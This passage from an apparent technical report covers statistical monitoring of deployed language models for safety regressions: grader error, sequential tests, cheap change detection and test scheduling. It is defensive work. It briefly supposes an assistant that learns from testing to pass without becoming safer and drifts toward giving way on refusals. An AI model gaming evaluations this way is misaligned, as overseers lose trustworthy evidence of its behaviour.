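The calculations so far assume that the grader makes no mistakes. If it instead catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the earlier formula for measured attack success rates turns true failure rates of 5% and 10% into measured rates of 9.25% and 13.5%. These errors shrink the difference and add false flags, so the bank now needs about 870 prompts per version to detect the rise. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the number needed increases from 1,140 with a perfect grader to about 3,800.

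The bank needs most of these extra prompts because the grader flags some harmless responses, and a person can correct those mistakes with little work. At a flag rate of 9%, 480 prompts produce only about 45 flagged responses. If a person reads those and corrects every mistake, the bank needs about 480 prompts instead of 870, even though the grader still misses 10% of the harmful responses.

More prompts do not help if the grader's errors differ between versions, or if the grader itself changes. An AI judge is a model, and its provider can update it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes keeping a fixed set of responses that people have already labelled and regularly having the current judge score them again. Changes in the deployed system can't affect these responses, so if their scores change, the judge has changed.

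Li tested the idea on ratings of answer quality. When the judge moved from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method attributed the change in scores to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, which also made the system look worse, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs. The method works only if the judge rescores the fixed responses often enough to reveal the change in time.

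Groups of similar prompts cause a different problem. A team might reach 430 prompts by writing 43 scenarios and generating ten variants of each. If an update breaks one scenario, many of its variants will probably fail together, so the team has fewer than 430 independent pieces of evidence. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent prompts as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the 430 prompts are worth about 150. With 0.5, they are worth fewer than 80.

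Running one prompt many times also measures that prompt's failure rate precisely but reveals little about other prompts. The verdict in Facchini's audit similarly depended on whether the calls or the founders' names counted as the sample. For a fixed number of runs, new scenarios usually provide more information about the whole system than new variants, and new variants more than exact repeats.

### What frequent testing does to false alarms

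A false alarm rate of 5% may be acceptable for one test a year. If the bank runs the same test every week and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Roughly half of these false alarms would be apparent improvements, but the chance of at least one apparent regression is still about 73%.

These figures treat the 52 tests as independent. If the bank compares every week's results with the same stored baseline, any error in that baseline affects all the tests. An unusually good baseline can then cause false alarms week after week, while other years have none.

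The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. The chance of a false alarm during the year then stays at or below 5%, but each test needs more prompts to keep its power at 80%.

| Tests a year | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Corrected threshold for each test | Prompts per version, 5% to 10% | Prompts per version, 2% to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
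| 1 | 5% | 5% | 430 | 1,140 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.25% | 610 | 1,620 |
| 12 | 46% | 0.42% | 760 | 1,990 |
| 52 | 93% | 0.096% | 940 | 2,490 |

A weekly test therefore needs a little more than twice as many prompts as an annual one to give the same protection, and the bank has to run it 52 times a year. This comparison slightly understates the value of weekly testing, because if a regression persists, the next week's test has another chance to detect it.

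Repeating the test after each alarm often takes fewer runs. If the bank reports a regression only when a second, independent test confirms the first, it will report a false one in about 0.25% of weeks, which gives a 12% chance of at least one false report over the year. When nothing has changed, the bank runs the extra test only two or three times a year. However, requiring confirmation lowers power, since two tests with 80% power both detect a regression only 64% of the time.

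Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that the Bonferroni correction becomes too cautious when successive tests reuse much of the same data, because it ignores how similar the tests are. The correction also requires the team to know in advance how many tests it will run.

Dashboards that update continuously make the problem worse. Li simulated the common practice of recalculating a test at the 5% level every time a new result arrives. The test raised false alarms in 75% of the simulated streams, none of which contained a change. In another 60 streams that did contain a change, 16 of the detections came before it.

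### Letting the evidence accumulate

Sequential tests let the bank check the results after every prompt and stop as soon as they are convincing. The mathematics is easiest to follow as a series of bets.

Suppose the bank knows that the old version fails 5% of its prompts and worries that the new one fails 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets on the higher rate. Each failure multiplies the gambler's money by 0.10/0.05, or 2. Each pass multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, a loss of about 5%. If the failure rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 1, so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average.

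A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching £20 to 1 in 20. The bank can therefore check after every prompt, for as long as it likes, and report a regression when the total reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. If the failure rate has risen to 10%, the alarm comes after about 160 prompts on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 430 prompts above, because the gambler needs to know the old rate and bets only on a rise. The main advantage is that a severe regression triggers the alarm much sooner than a slight one, and the bank doesn't have to guess beforehand how large it will be.

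### The test by Richter and colleagues, step by step

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied this idea to comparing two versions of a model when neither failure rate is known. Their test works on any behaviour that a program can score from 0 to 1, such as how toxic a response is. It proceeds as follows:

1. The tester sends the same prompt to the old and the new version.
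2. The scoring program gives the old version's response a score b and the new version's response a score b′.
3. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. It has learned from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the old version, and gives those higher numbers.
4. The tester multiplies the gambler's money by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
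5. If the money has reached 1/α, where α is the chosen false alarm rate, the tester reports a change and stops. For α = 5%, that is £20.
6. Otherwise the network trains on all the pairs so far, and the tester moves on to the next prompt.

The network has to place each bet before the result is known. If the two versions behave alike, training on earlier prompts gives it no advantage on the next one. If they differ, it gradually learns how, and the money starts to grow. For example, if φ gives the old response 0.1 and the new one −0.1, the money grows by 20%, and 17 such prompts in a row would take it past £20.

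The tolerance, ε, acts as a fee on every bet. With ε = 0, any lasting difference the network can learn will eventually set off an alarm, including differences nobody cares about. With ε = 0.0038, the fee takes about 0.4% of the gambler's money per prompt, which divides it by 45 over 1,000 prompts. Only a difference large enough to outweigh the fee can then set off an alarm. Richter and colleagues defined the distance between two versions as the largest average gap, φ(b) − φ(b′), that a network of this kind could find. They chose 0.0038 because it was the distance they measured between a Llama 3 model at its usual settings and the same model at slightly altered ones.

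To see how many prompts the test takes, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, saved ten altered copies of each, and compared the copies with the originals for toxicity. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the copies closest to the original Llama model in almost 80% of runs, and it took fewer prompts to detect copies that had changed more. When they compared the translation quality of two different models, the test detected the difference in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. They conclude that hundreds of prompts are enough.

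That conclusion holds for the large changes Richter and colleagues studied. They made the altered copies by training on examples of unsafe responses, which is much more drastic than most updates. Toxicity scores also provide some information about every response, whereas a bank's security test may produce one failure in a hundred prompts. Because φ stays between −½ and ½, no single prompt can more than double the gambler's money, so it takes at least five prompts to get from £1 to £20. If the new version fails 1% of prompts and the old one none, the bank has to run about 500 prompts on average to see five failures. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate.

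Richter and colleagues checked the sequential test for false alarms by comparing each original model with itself, but they repeated the test only 24 times. It gave one false alarm for Llama and none for the other models. An ordinary test recalculated after every batch gave two for Llama, two for Gemma and none for Mistral. These counts are too small to separate the methods, so the case for the sequential test depends on the mathematical proof.

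When Richter and colleagues added random errors to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates.

### Regressions that begin partway through, and newer tests

The test by Richter and colleagues detects any change in behaviour, including improvement. An earlier test by Podkopaev and Ramdas detects only harmful changes. It calculates the highest plausible error rate under the old conditions and keeps updating the lowest plausible rate under the new ones. It raises an alarm when the new rate exceeds the old one by more than a chosen tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed it for ordinary machine-learning classifiers, and it needs a correct label for each result, but a pass or fail from a security suite would meet that need.

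A regression that starts months into a monitoring period is harder to catch. The gambler betting on a 10% failure rate loses money steadily while the rate stays at 5%. After 500 prompts at that rate, £1 has typically shrunk to about two hundredths of a penny. A regression that starts then takes well over 500 further prompts to detect, instead of 160. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This detects regressions faster but eventually produces false alarms, so a team has to decide how often it can tolerate them. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes an alternative that combines such tests into a weighted sum, which keeps the overall false alarm rate under control.

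Looking only at the most recent results is simpler but gives up that guarantee. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored the scores of safety classifiers this way and set the alarm threshold using trial runs on unchanged data. False alarms became 5.4 times as common when the monitor received a more varied mix of traffic. A team using this method has to set the threshold on traffic that resembles its own.

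*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, November 2026) describes the newest of these tests, which also reduces the work of human graders. An AI judge assesses every prompt, and people label one prompt at a time until there is enough evidence to classify the update as improved, worsened or unchanged within a tolerance. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most 5%. This lets a team conclude that an update did no material harm, which it can't conclude just because an ordinary test raised no alarm.

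In simulations with 3,000 prompts and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the hardest case was a change of 7 points. That case required 1,535 human labels with a judge that was right 84% of the time and 518 with a nearly perfect judge. When the two versions gave identical answers to 85% of the prompts, people didn't need to label those prompts, and no case required more than 159 labels. All these results concern accuracy without an attacker.

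Zhou and colleagues also found that a rule under which people mostly check the cases where the judge is unsure needed, on average, 6.5 times as many labels as their own rule. People then rarely check a confident verdict, so each one they do check has to stand for many others, and a single unexpected result could overturn the estimate. The test can guard against this only by placing very small bets, which makes it slow. A team that sends its experts only the responses the judge is unsure about should therefore add a random sample of those it is confident about.

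## How can an unannounced change be noticed cheaply?

Providers usually give notice before they retire a model, but they may change their serving software or redirect some requests without telling anyone, so deployers don't know when to test. Running a full regression suite every hour would catch some of these changes but would be very expensive. Researchers have therefore developed much cheaper tests that detect whether a model's output has changed, but not whether the change is good or bad.

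The simplest signal would come from the provider. OpenAI's older API attaches a code, `system_fingerprint`, to each response, and OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that something behind the model had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending one fixed prompt to six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, although the account, prompt and settings stayed the same. The steadiest was a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, and even its most common code appeared in under 19% of responses, so a test triggered by every change of code would run almost constantly. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and leaves it out of its newer API.

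Ristea and Mavroudis also describe a stronger signal called cryptographic attestation, in which secure hardware signs each response to prove which configuration produced it. Only the provider can set this up, and AI services don't yet have the system of keys it requires, so for now deployers have to look for changes from outside.

### Log-probability tracking

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A log probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities, so 50% becomes −0.69 and 1% becomes −4.6. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer.

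Log probabilities reveal changes that are almost invisible in the text. Suppose an update raises the probability of one token from 40% to 41%. A tester who only counted how often the token appeared would need about 38,000 responses from each version to detect the difference with 80% power. The change is directly visible in the token's log probability, which rises from −0.92 to −0.89.

However, log probabilities also fluctuate between identical requests, for the same reasons that answers can vary at temperature zero. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with this by comparing averages:

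1. The tester sends the one-letter prompt "x", asks for a single token of output, and records the log probabilities.
2. The tester repeats the request over time, to collect a group of earlier responses and a group of later ones.
3. For each token, the tester averages the log probability within each group and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
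4. The tester shuffles all the responses into two random groups many times and recalculates S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the original value.

A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because most changes to a model alter all its weights, which slightly shifts the output probabilities for any prompt. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

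To measure how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered copies of each of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made the copies by fine-tuning the model, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise, in graded amounts. The test could detect even the mildest fine-tuning, a single training step on one ordinary conversation. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and changes the weights far less.

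Across the whole benchmark, log-probability tracking gave an altered copy a larger test statistic than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. The rate was 87.8% for an algebra quiz and 67.0% for a method that compares longer text responses. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with the text comparison and $332 with the quiz. The claim that log-probability tracking is 1,000 times cheaper is based on these figures. The $0.14 pays for only one request an hour, so collecting ten new responses to compare with ten old ones takes ten hours.

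The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (models as served by particular companies) every hour for more than four months. They compared each group of 24 responses with the 24 before it and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only when S exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and also passed a fixed minimum. A rule this strict would probably have missed changes as small as those in TinyChange.

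Nobody knows how many of the 37 detected changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about some of the earlier ones, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. Their study found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although one of these, a GPT-4o snapshot, returned 129 different fingerprint codes in the survey a few months later. The two studies cover different periods, but the contrast suggests that many changes to a provider's configuration barely affect the output.

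### Border inputs

A later method needs only the text of the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use border inputs, which are prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two or more tokens. If the model's internal scores for two leading tokens differ by δ, and T is the temperature, the probability of the first one is

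1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T)).

When the two tokens' scores are tied, each token has a probability of 50%. Suppose a tiny change to the model raises δ, the first token's lead, to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises only to 50.25%, which is very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the second token almost never appears. If the first token had already been well ahead, it would have appeared every time both before and after the change, and the test would have detected nothing.

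Exact ties should be rare, but border inputs are fairly easy to find because computers round the scores and small fluctuations between requests can tip a near tie either way. The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce different answers. If a prompt's results are evenly split between two answers, three tries have a 75% chance of showing both. The tester then sends each of five border inputs 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. In each later check, the tester sends each input three times, for 15 requests in all, and measures how far the mix has moved.

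On TinyChange, with nine open models, this method performed almost as well as log-probability tracking. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method would cost $67 and was slightly less accurate.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight persistent changes. A change counted as persistent if the mix of answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. One change matched the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two others may have been similar swaps, and the remaining five are unexplained. The researchers estimate that hourly checks on these endpoints would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. Average prices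 were about a tenth of GPT-4.1's, so most of the endpoints must have been cheap.

### Interfaces that hide the necessary data

Both methods depend on features that many APIs don't offer. When Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many companies, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, log probabilities are not supported with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The user who quoted it still obtained some log probabilities from GPT-5.1.

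Border inputs are more widely usable. The researchers found at least one on about three-quarters of the 131 inexpensive endpoints they tried. But the method needs a temperature at or near zero, and some newer models don't allow this. GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message in another forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, and Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. On two endpoints hosted by Amazon, the first token belonged to hidden reasoning, so the researchers could not see it.

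Deployers who use such models need a test that works on ordinary answers, which takes many more requests. Stability Monitor, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), sends 800 short requests per check. It converts the answers into lists of numbers, measures how far they are from an earlier set, and accumulates the evidence with a sequential test. In controlled trials, it detected a new model version or new serving software at the next check, but a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

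Another test, described in *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), offers a model several equivalent tools, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records how often the model picks each one. With 1,000 requests per model, it distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. When the researchers added a system prompt without changing the model, the test raised an alarm in 7% of cases, compared with 67% and 53% for two text-based tests.

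Wang and colleagues count those alarms as errors because they want to catch providers that secretly substitute a different model. But deployers looking for regressions would want to know about a new system prompt, since it could weaken refusals. A text-based test that reacts to the prompt may be more useful to them.

| Method | What the API must allow | Requests per check |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 1 an hour, compared in groups of 24 |
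| Border inputs | A temperature near zero and a visible first token | 15 |
| Stability Monitor | Ordinary short answers | 800 |
| AgentProv | Tool calls | 1,000 |

### What an alarm can't tell a deployer

An alarm from any of these methods doesn't show whether safety got worse, and many alarms have harmless causes. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm for a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. In one of the 37 changes found with log probabilities, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts text to tokens. Some endpoints are too unstable for alarms to be useful. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found that nearly every check of DeepInfra's version of the model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm, while the version hosted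 by the model's creator, Moonshot, triggered none.

The test can also miss a change that affects safety. A provider's safety classifier may act only on harmful requests, in which case changing it would not affect the answer to "x". The safety filter that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 could have gone unnoticed for this reason.

Changes that affect only some requests are also easy to miss. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault affected only 0.8% of requests, so a tester who sent one request an hour would have had an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server on any given day, and averaging the responses would then have diluted the effect. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual responses that remain unusual after allowing for any shift in the whole batch. Its purpose is to catch providers that send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model.

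A probe sent directly to the provider's API also can't detect changes to the deployer's own prompt, documents or tools. To detect these, the deployer can compute a hash (a short code that changes whenever a file does) of the prompt, each document and each tool description, and have a program start a test whenever a hash changes. This doesn't work for a tool run by an outside company, which can change its software without altering the description.

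### How an alarm can start a behavioural test

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap test to decide when to run a more thorough one. The bank's program would send the probes every hour. After an alarm, it would repeat the probes to check that the change had lasted, then run the regression suite, including the requests for other customers' balances. The bank would use the suite's results, rather than the alarm, to decide whether to block the assistant, adjust its prompt or carry on as before.

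This arrangement could save the bank a lot of testing. Log probabilities revealed 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year, and border inputs revealed eight, about 2.4 per endpoint per year. At those rates, alarms would trigger the full suite one to three times a year, rather than the 52 times of a weekly schedule. Because there would be fewer comparisons, each would also need less protection against false alarms and therefore fewer prompts.

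However, the old version is usually gone by the time an alarm sounds, so the bank has to rely on its stored results. It also needs to reset the alarm afterwards. Stability Monitor does this by making the latest set of answers the new baseline. A tester who uses border inputs may have to search for new ones, because the old prompts may no longer be borderline for the changed model.

Neither study by Chauvin and colleagues followed an alarm with a test of whether the model's refusals had changed, so we don't know how often the second step would find a security regression. Some dangerous changes trigger no alarm, so the bank would still need to run the suite on a schedule.

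### Systems that learn while people use them

All these methods assume that a model stays the same for a while and then changes. A system that learns during deployment would have no single moment of change, because its weights would keep changing as people used it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* distinguishes such a system from a chatbot that merely looks up stored text to remember a user's name. The essay, published in January 2026, says such learning had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models.

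Its example is a coding assistant that learns from how users react to its answers. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns that giving way after an objection tends to satisfy people, and starts to refuse less often. The results of refusal tests from six months earlier no longer describe its behavior, even though nobody has attacked it or released a new version.

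A change detector that compared each day with the day before, as in the field test of log probabilities, might never raise an alarm for drift this slow. Comparing each day with a fixed baseline would eventually raise one, but the date would depend mainly on the chosen threshold.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation whenever a system moved more than a set distance from the state evaluators had tested. Choosing what to measure is difficult, because a system could move much further by learning new programming libraries than by starting to answer a request it used to refuse. Frequent behavioural tests are also risky, because the system might learn from them how to pass without becoming safer. The essay suggests that developers could instead monitor the internal mechanisms that produce refusals, but acknowledges that the tools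 to do this don't yet exist.

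## For a fixed budget, how often should each kind of test run?

A deployer on a fixed budget has to choose between running a test more often and making it broader. One way to compare the options is mean exposure time, the average number of days between when a regression reaches users and when it is detected.

Suppose regressions arise at random times and the bank tests its assistant every T days. A regression is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so the next test comes T/2 days later on average. If each test detects the regression with probability p, independently of the others, the first detection takes 1/p tests on average. The bank therefore waits for 1/p − 1 further tests after the first, each T days apart, and the mean exposure time is

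T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

When the test never misses (p = 1), this reduces to T/2, a standard result that also appears in *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a textbook on inspecting and repairing equipment.

### A worked example

The inputs in this example are invented. The bank can commission an annual assessment that covers 90% of possible regressions and detects every one it covers, or run a weekly test that covers 30% and has an 80% chance of detecting a covered regression each run. A covered regression lasts 182.5 days on average with the annual assessment and 7 × (1/0.8 − 1/2) = 5.25 days with the weekly test. A regression that no test covers is assumed to last 365 days, until something else ends it, such as the model's retirement.

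| Testing | Calculation | Mean exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Annual assessment only | 0.9 × 182.5 + 0.1 × 365 | 201 days |
| Weekly test only | 0.3 × 5.25 + 0.7 × 365 | 257 days |
| Both | 0.3 × 5.25 + 0.6 × 182.5 + 0.1 × 365 | 148 days |

The last row assumes the annual assessment also covers everything the weekly test covers. The two together do much better than either alone, because the weekly test quickly catches the regressions it covers and the assessment eventually catches most of the others.

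The weekly test would match the annual assessment if it covered about 46% of regressions. Running it daily with the same 30% coverage would reduce the mean only from 257 days to 256, while one extra percentage point of coverage would reduce it by 3.6 days. Once the test runs weekly, the bank gains more from writing new cases than from running the old ones every night.

These averages treat all regressions as equally harmful. If the bank chose its weekly cases well, the 30% of regressions they cover might include most of those that could do serious damage, such as disclosing balances. The weekly test's coverage, weighted by harm, could then be well above the 46% it needs.

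### Assumptions that change the ranking

The annual assessment does better in this example partly because undetected regressions last a full year. If customers' complaints ended every regression within 30 days, the mean exposure would be 29 days with the annual assessment and 23 with the weekly test. The weekly test gives the lower mean exposure as long as undetected regressions end within about eight months. All the public incidents described earlier ended sooner than that, but regressions that only attackers notice could last longer, in which case the annual assessment does better.

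The example also generously assumes that the experts detect every regression they cover. If they detected only half, the mean exposure with the annual assessment would rise from 201 days to 283, which is longer than with the weekly test. The two approaches would give equal mean exposure if the experts detected about two-thirds.

The estimate for the weekly test relies on a different generous assumption, that each run has a new, independent chance of detecting a regression. In practice, repeated runs of the same prompts tend to miss the same regressions. In the worst case, the test never detects the 20% of covered regressions that it misses the first time. The mean for covered regressions then rises from about 5 days to 76, and the overall mean rises from 257 days to 278. Rewording some of the prompts each week would make the misses more independent.

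If a regression is live for only four days, a one-day annual test has about a 1% chance of running during that time. A weekly test has a 57% chance of running during it and, at p = 0.8, a 46% chance of detecting the regression, provided its test cases cover it.

The formula also assumes that results are available immediately. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews. Human reviewers scored the recordings, typically signing off their scores about seven days after the interview. A delay that long would more than double the weekly test's 5.25 days, so a team that relies on human graders may gain more by speeding up grading than by testing more often.

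Fixed dates also let developers prepare for a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns of this and considers unannounced checks at random times as an alternative. Randomness increases exposure, however, because more regressions begin in long gaps between tests than in short ones. If tests catch every regression, quarterly tests on fixed dates give a mean exposure of about 46 days, while tests at completely random times, averaging four a year, give 91 days. Testing on one random day in each quarter is a good compromise, with a mean exposure of about 53 days.

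A test before release removes all exposure to the regressions it detects. If every regression came from a planned change and the bank could afford the broad assessment before each change, only the uncovered 10% would reach users, and mean exposure would fall from 201 days to 37. The narrow test gains much less from running before release, because on a weekly schedule it already finds most of what it covers within days. If the bank ran it only once, before release, mean exposure would be 277 days, since no later test would catch a regression that got through. But an attacker may need only one day to collect other customers' balances, so for a requirement such as keeping balances private, the bank should test before release and keep testing afterwards.

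### How to divide the money

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the broad assessment costs £40,000 and each run of the narrow test costs £400. One assessment and 52 weekly tests then cost £60,800 a year. The bank could spend the same amount in other ways:

| Schedule | Mean exposure |
|---|---|
| Narrow test every 2.4 days, no assessment | 256 days |
| Assessment every 365 days, narrow test every 7 days | 148 days |
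| Assessment every 240 days, no narrow test | 145 days |
| Assessment every 261 days, narrow test every 30 days | 122 days |

The last schedule is the best possible under these assumptions. To find it, let C be the cost of running a test once and s the share of regressions that the bank relies on that test to catch, which is 30% for the narrow test and the remaining 60% for the assessment. Each test then adds sT(1/p − 1/2) days to the mean exposure and costs C/T a day. For any fixed budget, the mean is lowest when each test's interval is proportional to

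√(C / [s(1/p − 1/2)]).

Here that makes the interval between assessments about 8.7 times the interval between narrow tests. The budget then determines how long both intervals are.

At these prices, annual assessments with weekly tests are slightly worse than spending everything on assessments. Running the narrow test weekly instead of monthly costs the bank an extra £16,000 a year and reduces the mean by only about 5 days. Spending that money on more frequent assessments would reduce it by about 31 days. But the result depends heavily on the price of the narrow test. At £40 a run instead of £400, annual assessments with weekly tests would come within about a day of the best schedule for the same money. The £400 also doesn't cover the extra prompts that frequent tests need in each comparison to keep false alarms under control.

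### Inspection theory

Engineers have long faced the same problem with equipment that stands idle until an emergency, because its failures go unnoticed until somebody checks it. Nakagawa (1980), who studied a standby electric generator, credits the mathematicians Barlow and Proschan with summarising the best inspection schedules for such equipment. Some schedules minimise the expected cost up to the detection of a failure, while others minimise the expected cost per unit of time, assuming that a renewed unit goes back into service after each failure.

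*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* balances the cost of checking against the expected loss from an undetected failure. It gives an explicit solution when the loss is proportional to the time the failure goes undetected, an assumption also made when comparing mean exposure times. It also gives a schedule that limits the worst-case cost when the probability of failure is unknown, as it usually is for deployers, who can't predict how many regressions to expect next year. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* extends the theory to tests that can miss a failure.

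Zhang and Esposito apply this reasoning to AI agents. They assume that an agent's reliability drifts unpredictably, so an old test result becomes a less certain guide each week. If a round of testing costs c and takes place every h weeks, testing costs c/h a week. The variance of the estimate (a measure of its uncertainty) grows by q each week, so drift adds qh/2 on average between rounds. Multiplying this by κ, the cost to the company of one unit of variance, turns it into money. The sum of the two costs is lowest when

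h = √(2c / κq).

This holds when the sampling error of each round is small compared with the drift between rounds. A round that costs four times as much should run half as often, and if reliability drifts four times as fast, tests should run twice as often. The invented example followed the same square-root pattern, although it assumed sudden regressions rather than gradual drift.

To use the formula, a company needs to estimate how fast its agent drifts. Zhang and Esposito estimated this from 2,611 interviews, which reviewers scored in 14 batches between March and August 2026 for quality, including interruptions and whether sound and picture stayed in sync. After about five weeks, the uncertainty in an old score was as large as the largest change they had measured between consecutive production releases. They warn that this estimate is imprecise because a few sudden changes account for most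 of the drift. The five-week figure indicates when an old score is no longer much use, but the best testing interval depends on what testing and failures cost.

The same paper points out that testing does nothing to reduce a company's losses if the company can't repair what the tests reveal, or has already committed to a repair schedule. The bank therefore needs to keep part of its budget for engineers who can quickly change the prompt or add a filter, and for a plan to run without the assistant if the provider has withdrawn the old model.

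### The cost of testing every change

Change-triggered tests run whenever the system changes, so their annual cost depends on how often that happens. The interviewing agent had three production releases that affected its behaviour in a little over five months, or about seven a year. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a language-model application with more than 20 internal releases in four weeks, or at least 260 a year.

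At £400 a run, testing every release would cost £2,800 a year for seven releases and £104,000 for 260, compared with £20,800 for weekly tests. Human review time also grows with the number of runs. If each run produces 45 flagged responses, as in the earlier example of an imperfect grader, and a person needs two minutes for each, review would take about 10 hours a year for seven releases and 390 hours for 260. A £40,000 assessment before every release would cost £280,000 a year for seven releases and more than £10 million for 260, so few deployers could afford one except before major changes.

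A team with many releases can test several of them together. If Friday's test finds a regression after five changes that week, engineers can test the version from the middle of the week and keep halving the remaining changes, which takes at most three more rounds. Testing releases together saves money but can leave a regression live for a few days. The search works only when engineers can restore the earlier versions, so it can't isolate a change made by the provider.

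The team behind the quality gate ran it 38 times in those four weeks, and two runs led to a recommendation to roll back. The tests measured quality and found invented product features and lost context that ordinary software tests had missed. No release that passed was later marked for rollback, which the paper presents as a sign of stability. But both judgements came from the same gate, so any fault it couldn't detect would have passed every time.

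Testing the interviewing agent only at releases would not have been enough, because its reliability also changed materially between releases. Zhang and Esposito could not rule out that the provider had changed what it served under the company's fixed model names, or that settings kept outside the company's code repository had changed.

### Estimating coverage from past results

Coverage strongly affects all these results, and deployers rarely know their own. Testers of ordinary software have established ways to measure it, such as mutation testing, in which they insert faults and count how many the tests catch. Chishti and colleagues consider the lack of an equivalent for language models a fundamental open problem, because the inputs are natural language and many of the expected behaviours are unstated.

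One way to estimate coverage from past results comes from industrial safety. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010) examines sensors that monitor oxygen levels in a fire-prevention system. Technicians did a partial check every three months and a full check once a year. The partial check consisted of a visual inspection and some electronic tests. In the paper's data, the partial checks found 16 failed sensors and the full checks found 35.

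The partial checks found 16 of 51 failures, or 31%. This understates what they can detect, because the annual check replaced the fourth partial check and so found every failure from the last three months of the year. Brissaud and colleagues correct for this by multiplying by 12/9, which gives 42% coverage.

The bank could do the same by recording which regressions its regression suite catches and which only the annual assessment finds. It would have to leave out old weaknesses that the assessment discovers for the first time, and it would probably have far fewer than 51 cases to work with. The method also assumes that the full check finds every regression, but a red team misses some, so the bank would overestimate its suite's coverage.

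Adding the partial checks cut the chance that the fire-prevention system would fail when needed by about 80%, from about 1% to 0.2%. The reduction was this large because the system needed only two of its six sensors to work, so it would fail only if at least five were broken at once. For a single sensor with the same failure rate and coverage, the formula gives a reduction of only about 27%. The bank would gain as much as the fire-prevention system only if it had several independent safeguards against disclosing a balance. If its prompt and its filter both depend on the same model, one update could weaken both.

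The bank can also raise its coverage by turning each assessment's findings into stored cases, as Zhou recommends. In the first example, if this raised the weekly test's coverage from 30% to 40%, the mean exposure with both kinds of test would fall from 148 days to 130.

### Does more frequent scanning shorten exposure in ordinary security?

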